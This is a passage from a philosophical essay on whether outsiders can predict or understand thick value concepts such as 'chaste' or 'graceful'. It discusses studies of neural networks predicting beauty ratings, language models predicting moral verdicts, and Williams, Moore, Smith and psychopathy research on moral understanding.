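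Conwell and colleagues also tested 22 networks trained on images without labels, and these predicted the ratings as well as networks trained with labels. The networks' success therefore doesn't depend on being taught the names of objects, which might have mattered because people tend to like flowers and dislike weapons. Untrained networks, with random settings, always did worse than their trained counterparts. So the predictions depend on what a network has learned from many other images, much as the observer's guesses depend on a lifetime of seeing people marry and quarrel.

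### Art, faces and individual taste

The networks did much worse with art, partly because people disagree more about it. In a second set of more than 500 images, the correlation with beauty ratings was 0.88 for faces but only 0.45 for artworks. One person's ratings of the artworks correlated with everyone else's average at 0.28, compared with 0.58 for landscapes. When raters agree so little, their average is less stable and there is less for any program to predict.

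The researchers also fitted weights to one set of images and tested them on the other. Weights fitted to landscapes in one set predicted ratings of landscapes in the other with a correlation of about 0.46. Weights fitted to faces predicted almost nothing in the other set, with an average correlation of 0.06. These networks yielded one rule for beautiful faces and another for beautiful landscapes, but no general rule for beauty. A pattern theorist could join such rules with "or", but each new kind of object might need another rule, and the existing rules would give little guidance about it.

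Averages also hide differences between people. When Conwell and colleagues predicted each person's beauty ratings separately, the correlation averaged 0.43, ranging from slightly below zero for the least predictable person to 0.67 for the most predictable. People whose taste resembled the group's were generally easier to predict. In *Preserved Aesthetic Judgements in Parkinson's Disease* (2026), the rater's identity predicted liking and beauty ratings better than any feature of the artworks did.

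If beauty is judge-dependent, as Kölbel thinks, an outsider could handle these differences by learning a separate rule for each person. *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study, did something like this with features that are easier to interpret than a network's numbers. Seven people rated how much they liked each of 1,001 paintings, and another 1,359 people rated about 60 each online. The researchers then predicted the ratings from a weighted sum of 13 features. Computers measured nine of these, including contrast in hue, blur and the size of the largest region. Thirteen people with experience of art judged the other four, which were how concrete, dynamic and warm each painting was, and whether its mood was positive or negative.

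One group's ratings predicted other people's, and the method worked again with six new participants in *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2023). But an outsider without taste might not be able to supply all 13 features, because it may take some sensibility to notice that a painting is dynamic or that its mood is gloomy. Without the four features that people had judged, the predictions were worse but still far better than chance. Measured features alone also predicted how much people liked 716 photographs.

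The best weights differed from person to person. Among the online raters, 78% were in a group that mostly preferred concrete pictures such as scenery, 15% in one that preferred abstract art, and 7% in one that liked dynamic pictures such as cubist ones. In Caltech's *Computers predict peoples tastes in art*, John O'Doherty, one of the researchers, said the method had not explained some aspects of individual taste, which might depend on a painting's meaning or the viewer's past experience. An outsider could ask about both but couldn't see them in the picture.

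Zhang and Kreiman note in *Beauty is in the eye of the machine* that the program still had to learn from human ratings, much as Sibley's man without taste needed help from people with taste.

### Features that change sides

A recent film study found what looks like a real example of a feature that, like withholding the chocolate, counts in favor of some things and against others. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, Ekinci, Buhlmann and Kaiser (2026) had 37 people watch *Home*, a nature documentary, and 30 others watch *Loving Vincent*, an animated film in the style of van Gogh's paintings. The viewers watched without sound and moved a slider to show how appealing they found each moment.

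The researchers took twelve measurements from the frames, covering color, symmetry, motion and how well the parts of the image fit together. They fitted weights to some segments of a film and used them to predict the ratings of a segment they had left out. This worked for both films, and weights fitted to one film also predicted ratings of the other better than chance. The color measurements contributed most to the predictions. In both films, viewers tended to prefer colorful frames and to favor blue and green over yellow and red.

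In *Home*, viewers preferred frames whose parts resembled one another and combined well into a whole, while in *Loving Vincent* such frames got lower ratings. Measures of these features helped to predict ratings within each film, but predictions from one film to the other were better without them.

Ekinci and colleagues suggest that people may look at painterly images more reflectively and enjoy working them out. They also point out that the network behind these measures was trained on photographs of places, so it may measure paintings badly. If the first explanation is right, viewers respond to the feature differently depending on the kind of work, as Walton would expect. *The perceived beauty of art* reports a similar result for 1,614 Western oil paintings, where the measurements that predicted beauty varied by art period.

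A neutral rule could account for such reversals by including the kind of film or the period of the painting. But an outsider who had studied only *Home* would have had no reason to include the kind of film. Her rule would have correctly predicted judgments of further scenes from *Home* but been wrong about the next film.

### Moral verdicts from short descriptions

Moral cases are harder to test because a photograph rarely shows why someone acted. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) used one-sentence scenarios instead, such as a farmer shooting a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. They wrote 300 scenarios with the help of a language model, 50 for each of six kinds of action. Each of the 101 participants judged 50 scenarios by choosing "blame", "support" or "neutral".

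For each kind of action, a program grouped scenarios that had drawn similar judgments. A language model then looked for circumstances that were common in one group and rare in the others. The researchers instructed it to use short phrases and no moral terms. For stealing, the list included "food for family", "urgent need" and "during disaster". The language model marked which of these circumstances each scenario contained, and another program learned how much weight to give each one. Finally, the researchers tested whether the weights predicted the most common verdict on scenarios they had held back.

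The predictions were right about 60% of the time overall. When the researchers asked the same language models for a verdict directly, the models were right about 30% of the time, partly because one of them often failed to answer in the required form. The accuracy of the predictions varied widely between actions. The table gives the lowest and highest scores from nine versions of the test, which combined three language models with three sets of instructions.

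| Action | Share of scenarios where the prediction matched the most common verdict |
|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 82–94% |
| Stealing | 76–90% |
| Euthanasia | 62–78% |
| Illegal protest | 34–56% |
| Lying to support someone | 20–50% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 22–38% |

Guessing at random among the three verdicts would be right a third of the time, so the method was almost useless for lies told out of self-interest. The high scores also need to be compared with a simple baseline, because if people supported nearly every killing that protected someone, a program could score 90% by always answering "support".

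The verdicts on lying may have a neutral pattern despite the low scores. Phrases of two to five words about people, places and tools may leave out what matters about a lie, such as what the listener would have done if she had known the truth. For euthanasia and illegal protest, Morlat and colleagues got better results when they used circumstances they had chosen while writing the scenarios. So at least some of the failures came from a poor choice of features.

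That improvement also shows how much the result depends on who chooses the features. The language model had learned from human writing, and it chose its phrases after seeing which scenarios people had judged alike. The scenarios it saw appear to have included the ones the researchers later used for testing. An outsider in the village, by contrast, has to decide what to write down before she knows what will matter.

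The descriptions weren't entirely neutral either. "Steals" and "looting" arguably already imply that an act is wrong. In the farmer's case, the language model marked "armed attacker" as present, although the scenario doesn't say that the stranger had a weapon or attacked anyone. If the phrase refers to the stranger, the model added the detail that would best justify the shooting.

The human verdicts are a less stable standard than the beauty ratings, because only about 17 people judged each scenario. The figures for the farmer correspond to ten people supporting him, four neutral and three blaming him. If three of his supporters had been neutral instead, support and neutrality would have tied. Some of the program's errors may therefore match the verdicts a larger sample would have given.

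### Systems trained on ordinary text

The most impressive scores come from programs trained on value words. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model called Delphi on a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. On cases from the same collection that were held out from training, Delphi answered 92.8% correctly. GPT-3, then one of the most capable language models, scored 60.2%.

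Delphi could also handle some reversals of the kind that McDowell's supporters appeal to. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

But Delphi started as a language model already trained on a large amount of human writing, in which people often praise rescuers and condemn pointless killing. Its questions could also contain value words, such as "fake" in "helping a friend spread fake news". Its success shows that people's moral judgments follow patterns in how they talk, but leaves open whether a program could find those patterns in neutral facts. The test cases also came from the same collection as the training cases, so they weren't a strong test of how Delphi handles unfamiliar situations. The public later sent Delphi more than four million questions, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that its answers showed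 biases and inconsistencies.

Value words may also have helped networks predict people's ratings of images. In the study by Conwell and colleagues, the networks that came closest to those ratings had learned to match pictures with their captions, and the researchers point out that a caption might read "a picture of a beautiful sunset". The best of these networks accounted for 87% of the stable differences in ratings, compared with 73% for the best network trained on images alone. But the caption-trained networks had also learned from hundreds of times as many images as the networks trained for standard object recognition, so the captions may not explain the whole gap. Among networks that had learned from the same images, replacing image-only training with caption training improved the results by at most five percentage points.

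A program trained on text may also respond to facts that have nothing to do with the act being judged. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, held 12,000 conversations with two small language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each conversation, the user mentioned a profession, such as judge or debt collector, and discussed ordinary work without expressing any moral opinion. The user then asked the model to rate how wrong an act was from 0 to 100.

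Gemini rated killing close to 100 whatever the user's profession. But average ratings of breaking the law differed by up to 36 points between professions in GPT-4.1 mini, and by up to 22 in Gemini. The user hadn't broken any law, so their profession shouldn't affect how wrong the act is. The variation might be justified because "breaking the law" covers both jaywalking and fraud, and a debt collector's question may suggest a different crime from a community organizer's. Describing the act more fully would remove this ambiguity. As they stand, the ratings show that a program can treat the most severe acts consistently and still be unreliable about disputed ones, where an outsider most needs help.

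### From familiar cases to all possible cases

On a strong version of McDowell's premise about the outsider, someone without the relevant sensibility would predict value judgments no better than chance. The image studies count against this, since they show that neutral features carry a good deal of information about what people find beautiful. The moral study suggests that such features also carry some information about what people blame.

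A network that accounts for 57% of the differences in beauty ratings has not found the extension of "beautiful", even if the average rater is always right. Jackson, Pettit and Smith don't claim that anyone has yet found a complete pattern, so they can treat the remaining errors as ones a better program could fix. McDowell's supporters can treat them as the cases that require sensibility. Both sides expect partial success, so the percentages can't settle the dispute.

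A harder test would use thick concepts, such as cruelty, and unfamiliar cases. Researchers could ask people who don't know the purpose of the study to describe thousands of acts without using value words, and ask others to say which are cruel. They could then train a program only on acts that cause physical pain and test it on acts that cause none, such as reading someone's diary aloud at lunch or leaving a neighbor out of an invitation. If the program predicted people's verdicts about as well as one person predicts everyone else's, it would be hard to maintain that cruel acts have no similarity an outsider could recognize in neutral terms.

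Even then, the strong reading of the shapelessness thesis could hold for acts that nobody has described yet, because a finite test can't cover every possible case. That limit applies to any rule people learn from examples, so it is no special reason to expect this one to fail. But it matters which cases the test leaves out. If the village observer's rule correctly predicts 95 of the next 100 verdicts, she can trust it about ordinary visits and marriages, but she has much less reason to trust it about the widow's lodger, because nobody in the village has made that kind of arrangement before.

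## Whether understanding a value concept requires sharing its point of view

Suppose the village observer's rule is right about the widow's lodger and continues to be right, so that she predicts every verdict the villagers give with the word "chaste". She still can't see why any of it matters to them. Does she understand the word?

Philosophers give four main answers to the question of what an outsider needs in order to understand a community's concept of chastity. Some say she only needs to know exactly where the word applies. Others say she must also know the concept's point, meaning what people use it for and why they sort conduct in this way. On a stricter view, she must be able to imagine caring about chastity as the community does. On the strictest view, she must care about it herself.

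### Knowing a concept's point

The view that she lacks nothing is harder to refute than it looks. She could also learn to predict how the villagers would explain why an arrangement is unchaste, which excuses they would accept and when they would apologize, so it isn't enough to object that she can't explain it herself. If she predicted all of that, she could live among them for years without anyone noticing that she didn't share their point of view.

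A comparison with chess suggests that someone who applies a concept correctly could still be missing something. A woman could learn to recognize checkmate from a rule about where the pieces stand: the king is under attack, and no legal move ends the attack. She would never misclassify a position. But if nobody had told her that each player is trying to checkmate the other, she would not know why the game stops there or why one player looks pleased. She could learn this from a single sentence, though, without caring about chess at all, so she may lack only one more fact about what people do.

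The philosopher Julius Kovesi also thought that sorting things correctly is not enough. AAPAE's *Julius Kovesi on concepts and moral philosophy* explains his view that nobody can grasp a term's meaning from a list of its instances, even a correct one. For example, chemists may discover more elements than the 118 now known, and someone who had only memorized those 118 would not know what to look for. This example doesn't count against the observer, because she can already classify new cases. The foreword to Kovesi's *Moral Notions* is more relevant, because it traces the concept of a table to activities such as sitting down to eat and furnishing houses, and moral concepts to activities such as finding fault and deciding how to behave.

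By that standard, the observer needs to know that the villagers use "chaste" when they choose wives, warn their daughters and decide whose house to avoid, all of which she can record. If understanding a concept requires only knowing its point, an outsider can understand it as long as she is allowed to study people as well as acts.

### Williams's anthropologist

Williams asks for more than this. He says that to anticipate how people use a thick concept, an observer has to "grasp imaginatively" its evaluative point, and can't treat the concept merely as an odd way of dividing up neutral features. The observer can then report what the locals say and even join their discussions of whether the concept applies. But he may never adopt the concept himself, just as he may understand a society's ideas about witchcraft without believing in witches.

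To see what imagination might add, suppose the village observer puts her rule aside. She imagines that her family's standing depends on its women being above suspicion and that she would be ashamed to damage it. She then asks what would worry her about the lodger. She may realize at once that it matters whether he has his own entrance and whether the widow's sister also sleeps in the house, since a witness would keep people from talking. She used her own capacity for shame and worry to see these details as reasons, rather than finding them in a table of past verdicts.

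Imagining the concern is less than sharing it, because it doesn't change how she lives. She doesn't think any less of the widow, and she goes on visiting whomever she likes. Similarly, an actor can work out what a jealous husband would do next without being jealous himself.

Williams required imagination because he thought the observer couldn't anticipate the villagers' use of the word without it. If she can already predict their use perfectly, that reason no longer applies, and anyone who still requires imagination needs another. Perhaps without it she would see the sister's presence only as a sign that the villagers will approve, and not as a reason to approve. But she could also know, as a fact about them, that they dread suspicion and think a witness prevents it. It is hard to say what imagination adds to complete knowledge of their reasons, except perhaps knowledge of what it is like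 to be moved by them.

In *Maxims and thick ethical concepts* (2006), A. W. Moore calls the two positions an engaged and a disengaged grasp of a thick concept. Someone with a disengaged grasp can recognize when the concept applies and understand people who use it. Someone with an engaged grasp is also prepared to use it herself, in thinking and acting as well as speaking. The villagers have an engaged grasp of "chaste", while Williams's anthropologist has a disengaged one.

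This distinction leads to a puzzle. Suppose the headman says "The widow is chaste", and the observer agrees that he has spoken truly. It seems she should be willing to say so herself, but she isn't, because she doesn't use that concept. Williams answers with an example from school slang. Pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds", and by custom only members of the school may use the name. An outsider can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but he can report that Smith said so and add that what Smith said is true.

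Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, points out a flaw in this comparison. The outsider can always use the building's ordinary name to say where Robertson is, whereas Williams denies that "chaste" has a neutral equivalent. Moore prefers a comparison with time. In 1960, people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We understand what they knew and can see that it was knowledge, but we can no longer truthfully say, "Nobody has ever walked on the moon." We can say that nobody had done so before 1969, but that isn't quite what they knew, because their knowledge had nothing to do with 1969.

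Moore suggests that the observer can similarly see that the villagers' judgments are knowledge without sharing their ethical point of view. She only has to mention their concept, not use it, as when she explains why they call the widow chaste. He admits that the comparison isn't perfect, since we can still say the old sentence about the moon, though falsely, while the observer doesn't apply "chaste" to anyone. But it makes it easier to accept that someone may be unable to make a judgment for reasons other than failing to understand it.

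The observer might instead think the headman's statement is false. Williams compares ethical concepts with magical ones. If a villager says that a curse killed the cow, an outsider can deny it, because the claim conflicts with what she believes about causes. Perhaps calling the widow chaste also implies that it is right to shun unchaste women, which the observer denies. Williams thinks this depends on whether the everyday judgments of people who never question their practices already imply answers to questions about those practices. But even if they do, the observer must understand the word well enough to see the implication before she can reject it.

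### How much the observer has to bring

Kirchin defends a position between observing a concern and sharing it. He thinks that to understand a concept, an anthropologist has to appreciate why people use it, but doesn't have to sincerely hold the evaluation herself. He begins with an easy case, in which an anthropologist who has the concept of a taboo meets a group that applies it to foods and games she would never have thought taboo. She can follow their usage because she already knows what it is to treat something as utterly unacceptable.

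Kirchin then invents a more alien concept, "schmaboo", which resembles "taboo" but applies only to what physically disabled people do, never applies after dark, and carries the death penalty. The anthropologist has nothing like it and would be appalled to use it. Still, she can compare the group's verdicts with her own ideas of taboo, blame and reasonable limits, and she can pretend for a while to be a member of the group. On this reading, Williams requires her to share only a general interest that the alien concept draws on, such as an interest in marking some conduct as seriously out of bounds.

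This explains how people can understand societies whose values they find repellent, but it leaves open how general the interest may be. If an interest in forbidding things is enough, almost everyone meets the requirement for "chaste", including the observer before she begins studying the society. If she needs an interest in sexual restraint in particular, many competent anthropologists will fail to meet it. Kirchin offers no measure of this, and expects that how close one concept is to another will often have to be judged case by case.

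He does doubt that someone restricted to concepts such as chair and table, together with bare approval and disapproval, could apply the word to new cases. But this is again a doubt about her ability to predict how the word is used, so it doesn't show what a perfect predictor would lack.

Iris Murdoch was less hopeful about what imagination can achieve. As Bergqvist (2018) explains in *Moral Perception, Thick Concepts and Perspectivalism*, Murdoch thought that serious moral disagreements can arise from different views of the world as a whole. One person may then be unable to see how the other applies a word to new cases, or the point of doing so. Imagining a concern they lack wouldn't be enough, because each would also have to see different facts as important. This is a reason to expect that disengaged understanding will often be partial, but it doesn't show that someone must adopt the other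 view to understand it.

### The blind color user and the amoralist

Michael Smith, one of the three philosophers who argued that moral words must follow a learnable pattern, imagines a perfect user of color words in *The Moral Problem* (1994). She has been blind from birth, but a machine lets her feel through her skin how surfaces reflect light. When a scarf reflects light as ripe tomatoes do, she feels a particular tingle on her arm and calls the scarf red. Her color judgments are right at least as often as those of sighted people.

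A woman who has never seen anything can use the word "red" well enough to pick ripe tomatoes and to correct a sighted friend who has misjudged a scarf in bad light. The surfaces themselves explain her use of the word, as they explain ours, so she isn't just reporting what sighted people call red. Some philosophers think she still hasn't mastered color words, because mastery requires being able to have the right visual experiences. Others think her ability to apply the words is enough.

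Smith argues that her accuracy can't settle this dispute, since both sides accept it. He then applies the same reasoning to the amoralist, who judges that some acts are wrong but doesn't care. David Brink argued in the 1980s that such a person is possible, which would mean that moral judgment does not by itself motivate. It would also bear on the case of the village observer, because someone could then fully understand "wrong" without being moved by it.

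To account for the amoralist, Hare had already suggested that someone can use a value word in inverted commas, to allude to other people's judgments without making one of his own. A bored young man who says he "ought" to call on his aunt may mean only that his family expects it. If the amoralist always uses value words this way, he understands what other people condemn but never judges that anything is wrong.

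But Brink's amoralist needn't talk like this. Suppose Paul reads the arguments about factory farming and concludes that it is wrong. Nearly everyone he knows thinks it is fine, so by "wrong" he can't mean that other people condemn it. He finds mistakes in his friends' defenses of it, and when someone shows him that one of his own arguments is bad, he replaces it with a better one. Then he buys the cheapest bacon in the shop and feels no regret. When a campaigner tells him that factory farming is wrong, he answers, "Yes, it is, but I don't care." He seems to agree with her. If he begins to care ten years later, he will probably say that he had known all along that it was wrong, not that he has finally learned what the word means.

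Smith accepts that Hare's explanation doesn't fit someone like Paul, who isn't describing other people's opinions, just as the blind woman isn't describing what other people see. Smith says instead that an amoralist tries to make a moral judgment and fails. He thinks anyone who judges that an act is right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. People can therefore make moral judgments and be too weak-willed or depressed to act on them. But Paul is calm and clear-headed, so Smith has to say that Paul is irrational in some less obvious way or that he hasn't judged factory farming to be wrong. Paul's skill with the word "wrong" doesn't refute this, because Smith doesn't deny that Paul has that skill.

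Smith therefore needs other evidence that moral judgment and motivation belong together. He points out that when a good, strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation usually changes too. If she plans to vote for one party and a friend convinces her that she ought to vote for another, she will normally come to want to vote for the other party. Brink's side can explain this by saying that she wants to do whatever is right. Smith thinks this makes her seem less good, since good people care directly about honesty or the welfare of their children and friends, and not only about doing right.

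That seems unfair to people who are unsure what to do. A juror who wants to reach the right verdict, whatever it turns out to be, is not obviously worse than one who cares only about the defendant. Smith's evidence also comes from people who are already good, so we may learn from it how their concern works without learning what a person needs to understand "wrong".

The comparison with color also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Smith wants. His blind woman has never seen red, but someone who loses her sight at forty still knows what "red" means and can remember what red looks like. If moral concern is to "wrong" as sight is to "red", then a person who once cared and no longer does should still understand "wrong". The comparison suggests at most that a person must at some time have been able to feel the concern, or must be able to imagine it, not that she must feel it now. Studies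 of blind people could help answer whether even the woman blind from birth lacks anything important, and studies of patients bear on the amoralist in a similar way.

### Concepts that people reject

The view that understanding requires caring is hard to test with the word "wrong", because few people say they reject that word. Many people do reject "chaste", "lewd" and "blasphemous". Davis says that someone may have no objection to lewd language yet be unable to deny that an example is lewd when another person points it out. Such a person can use the word competently but prefers to avoid it.

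In 1895, a lawyer asked Oscar Wilde in court whether a certain story was blasphemous, and Wilde replied that the word was not one of his. He clearly knew what it meant. A comedian who sets out to shock a religious audience also has to know what is blasphemous, and one who grew up in a devout family but lost her faith may know this better than most believers. If understanding the word required sharing the religious concern behind it, she would have stopped understanding it when she lost her faith.

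Jonathan Dancy argues that rejecting a concept requires knowing its point. Suppose a villager's daughter refuses to call anyone chaste because the word makes a woman's sexual conduct a matter of her family's honor. To make this objection, she has to know what people use the word to praise and why. Someone who could only list the chaste acts wouldn't know whether there was anything to object to. Dancy's argument therefore counts against both the view that perfect prediction is enough for understanding and the view that understanding requires caring. It less clearly supports the view that understanding requires imagination. The daughter knows from experience how it feels to value chastity, but a visitor might make the same objection after reading a good history of the village.

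Those who think understanding a value concept requires caring about it could reply that people who reject "chaste" understand it only in inverted commas, as a word for what others call chaste. Moore's distinction makes for a more plausible reply. He holds that nobody can use a thick concept without taking on certain practical commitments. Perhaps, then, a person has to care about chastity to *use* the concept, but not to understand it. Even this may be too strong, because a comedian might say, "That joke was blasphemous, which is why I told it", and she seems to be using the word, not just reporting what believers would say. Either "blasphemous" has lost its evaluation for her, or someone can use an evaluative word without sharing the evaluation.

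Moore also discusses how whole societies come to reject a concept. Williams thought that many modern people have given up the concept of chastity or drifted away from it. Moore imagines people who use a concept to mark a distinction they think reflects a genetic difference. When they discover that no such difference exists, they lose the confidence they need to keep using the concept. They can't easily regain that confidence while they remember the discovery, but they can still see what they used to mean.

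He thinks this is a problem for accounts that split thick concepts into a description and an attitude. If those accounts were right, people who dropped the attitude could keep the description and go on classifying acts the same way. Kirchin adds that people don't even try to do this, because once they stop caring about chastity, they have no reason to group those acts together. But that shows only that the description would be useless to them. An old tax on windows must have given people a reason to count the windows in a house. They lost that reason when the tax ended, but anyone could still count the windows.

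Blackburn has the same worry about "cute" as about the school bully. Some men use the word to praise a way of dressing, talking and walking that they want women to adopt. Kirchin answers that critics can object without separating the description from the attitude. They can say that the men's way of seeing women is cruel or demeaning and point to the lives it makes worse. He adds that separating the two makes nobody more likely to persuade the men, since a critic who has described the clothes neutrally still has to explain what is wrong with admiring them. In either case, a critic can understand exactly what the men see in cuteness and oppose it more for that reason.

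### Judging for oneself in aesthetics

Aesthetics seems to offer a further reason to think that the perfect predictor falls short. Richard Wollheim argued in the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980) that judgments of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object, and that one person can pass them on to another only within very narrow limits. This claim, often called the acquaintance principle, fits how people talk. If a friend says "It's a beautiful film" and then admits she hasn't seen it, we feel misled and expect her to say instead that it is *supposed* to be beautiful. We don't react this way if she tells us, without having seen it, that the film lasts three hours.

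The observer might turn from "chaste" to "graceful" and be equally reliable. She could read the measurements of a vase still in its crate and correctly predict that everyone with taste will call it graceful. According to Wollheim's principle, she wouldn't be entitled to judge that it is graceful. But a connoisseur who had read the same measurements and hadn't seen the vase wouldn't be entitled to judge either, and he plainly understands the word. Because the principle requires experience of the particular object being judged, and understanding a word isn't tied to any one object, it doesn't show that the observer fails to understand "graceful".

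When the crate is opened, the connoisseur can look at the vase and see that it is graceful. If the observer looks and still has to rely on her measurements, she is in the position of Sibley's man without taste. Her reliance on them would be better evidence that she lacks something than Wollheim's principle is, but it wouldn't settle whether what she lacks is part of understanding "graceful" or a separate ability to perceive grace.

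The principle is controversial. People call the lost statue of Zeus at Olympia magnificent because ancient writers who had seen it said so, and it would be strange to insist that people today have no idea whether it was. Robert Hopkins distinguishes two explanations of why it seems wrong to adopt someone else's aesthetic judgment. Testimony might be unable to give us knowledge of an object's beauty, or it might give us that knowledge while a further rule requires us to look for ourselves before we judge. On the second explanation, the observer could know from her measurements that the vase is graceful, and would break a rule only by announcing this as her own judgment.

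Someone can understand an aesthetic word without being entitled to judge whether it applies. A music critic who has gone deaf can't judge a quartet written after she lost her hearing, unless she can hear it in her mind as she reads the score. But she still understands her old reviews, and she knows what a friend means by calling the quartet's slow movement graceful.

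## People who use value words without the usual feelings

Psychiatrists and neurologists have described people who seem to talk competently about right and wrong without the usual feelings. These people could show that understanding a value word doesn't require feeling, but only if they really lack the feeling and really are competent with the word, both of which are hard to establish.

### Moral wrongs and school rules

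The usual description of psychopathy, a personality disorder, includes callousness, lying and a lack of guilt. Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book shaped the modern diagnosis, compared psychopathy to color blindness. Sackris quotes Cleckley's account in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* of a patient for whom goodness, beauty and humor had no real meaning, though the man would glibly say he understood.

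Psychologists have tested this idea by asking people to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most people think talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting a classmate would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three draw this distinction.

In a 1995 study, James Blair used eight stories set in a school. In the four moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks one over, smashes the school piano or takes someone's bag. In the four conventional ones, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission and a child turns his back on the teacher. Blair asked participants whether each act was all right, how bad it was and why, and whether it would be all right if the teacher said anybody could do it.

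Blair tested ten men with psychopathy in a secure institution, and six of them failed to distinguish moral from conventional wrongs as other people do. They said that talking in class, like hitting, would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair had expected the opposite error, that they would say hitting was acceptable if the teacher allowed it. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often when they explained why an act was bad. Blair proposed that they lacked a normal reaction to other people's distress, which most children need to learn how hurting someone differs from merely breaking a rule.

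Sackris objects that an influential conclusion rests on six people, who may have condemned everything to seem reformed. That would explain why they judged talking in class so harshly, but it explains less well why they seldom mentioned victims, since people trying to impress an interviewer would have good reason to mention them.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that offenders couldn't do well by calling every act a moral wrong. They had 109 imprisoned offenders classify each act as either a moral or a conventional wrong. An offender's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did, although some components of the score did, and so did IQ. In the new version, however, an offender could succeed just by knowing which acts *other people* regard as moral wrongs, which is all that Hare's inverted-commas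 use of "wrong" requires.

Sackris says that every attempt to repeat Blair's result has failed, but one of the studies he cites had a less clear result. Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, used Blair's stories with 115 boys in secure care or young offenders' institutions in England. Boys with high, medium and low psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional transgressions equally well until the interviewer asked them to suppose that the teacher allowed the act. The high scorers then drew the distinction less sharply than the medium scorers. But unlike Blair's men, they found both kinds of act more permissible than the low scorers did. The study had no comparison group of boys who hadn't offended.

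Even a clear failure on this task would be hard to interpret, because someone who thinks it wrong to talk in class even if the teacher allows it might understand the word "wrong" and just have unusually strict views.

### Other tests of moral judgment

A larger body of research uses dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that would otherwise kill five people. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used such dilemmas, and others asked people to rank reasons for a moral decision. The average correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for only about 2% of the variation in answers. The correlation was only 0.03 among unpublished studies, so the published ones may exaggerate the link.

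Many participants were students or members of the public who had filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and few of them would qualify for a diagnosis. The dilemmas are also a poor test of understanding, since even moral philosophers disagree about whether to push the man off the bridge.

In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found that students with strong psychopathic traits differed from other students in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable. These students seem like amoralists, but *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathic traits did affect some moral judgments in samples of the general public when the researchers asked about emotional distress separately from physical injury. Standard dilemmas are mostly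 about death and injury, so studies that use them could miss such a difference.

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes another study that bears on whether such people are only reporting other people's opinions. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they themselves found an act acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in what they think society accepts. If so, people high in these traits don't simply know the common view and disagree with it.

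### Whether people with psychopathy lack the feeling

Nearly normal moral judgment in people with psychopathy would be evidence that moral judgment doesn't require feeling, but only if they really lack feeling. Recent work casts doubt on whether they do, too. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarizes a 2025 review by Larsen and three colleagues of 66 empathy studies. The studies covered 5,711 people assessed with the standard psychopathy checklist, and 89% of the 1,672 statistical results showed no significant link between psychopathy and empathy.

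That figure doesn't rule out a link. If there were no link, and the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, about 84 of the 1,672 results should have been significant by chance, but 182 were. Larsen and colleagues suspect that flexible analysis methods produced many of the significant results, and the studies with more statistical power found slightly fewer links.

Questionnaires given to the general public suggest the opposite. *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 300 adults by Goodhew and Edwards, in which people's answers about empathy accounted for 58% of the variation in how callous they rated themselves. The link may be so strong partly because the two questionnaires ask about much the same thing. Someone who says that other people's suffering doesn't bother him will score high on callousness and low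 on empathy.

So the offenders who can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention may have fairly ordinary empathy. If they do, they are no evidence that a person can understand "wrong" without it. A convincing study would measure feeling and moral understanding in the same people, and compare those who clearly lack the feeling with those who don't.

### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

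Brain injuries provide better evidence that feeling has changed, because doctors can compare a patient with the same patient before the injury. Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, often keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules but begin to behave badly and make ruinous decisions. They report weaker emotions and have trouble recognizing emotions in others' faces and voices. Their condition is not simply acquired psychopathy, since *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), a review of imaging research, found mostly no relationship between psychopathy and this part of the brain.

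Much of the evidence about these patients' moral reasoning comes from one man, whom Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested in 1991. He could think of solutions to social conflicts, foresee their consequences and reason well about moral dilemmas, yet his own life had fallen apart after surgery for a brain tumor. His answers may not be typical. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave dilemmas to six patients with this damage, who were more willing than other people to approve of directly harming one person to save several. They answered much as other people did when the case didn't involve a conflict between a strong aversion and a large benefit.

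The philosopher Adina Roskies uses such patients against internalism, the view that anyone who believes she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. She argues that the patients believe certain acts are right but aren't motivated to do them. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), she contends that the patients refute the strong claim, and that internalists can avoid this only by weakening it until it is no longer interesting. Michael Smith might accept the weaker claim and call the patients practically irrational. Their disastrous decisions about their own affairs give that description some support.

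Michael Cholbi replied that the patients may have no moral beliefs. He accepted that they understand moral concepts and reason well with them. But a person can reason from an assumption she doesn't believe, and we normally judge what people believe partly by how they act and feel. If a man says the ice is too thin and then walks across it, we doubt that he believes it.

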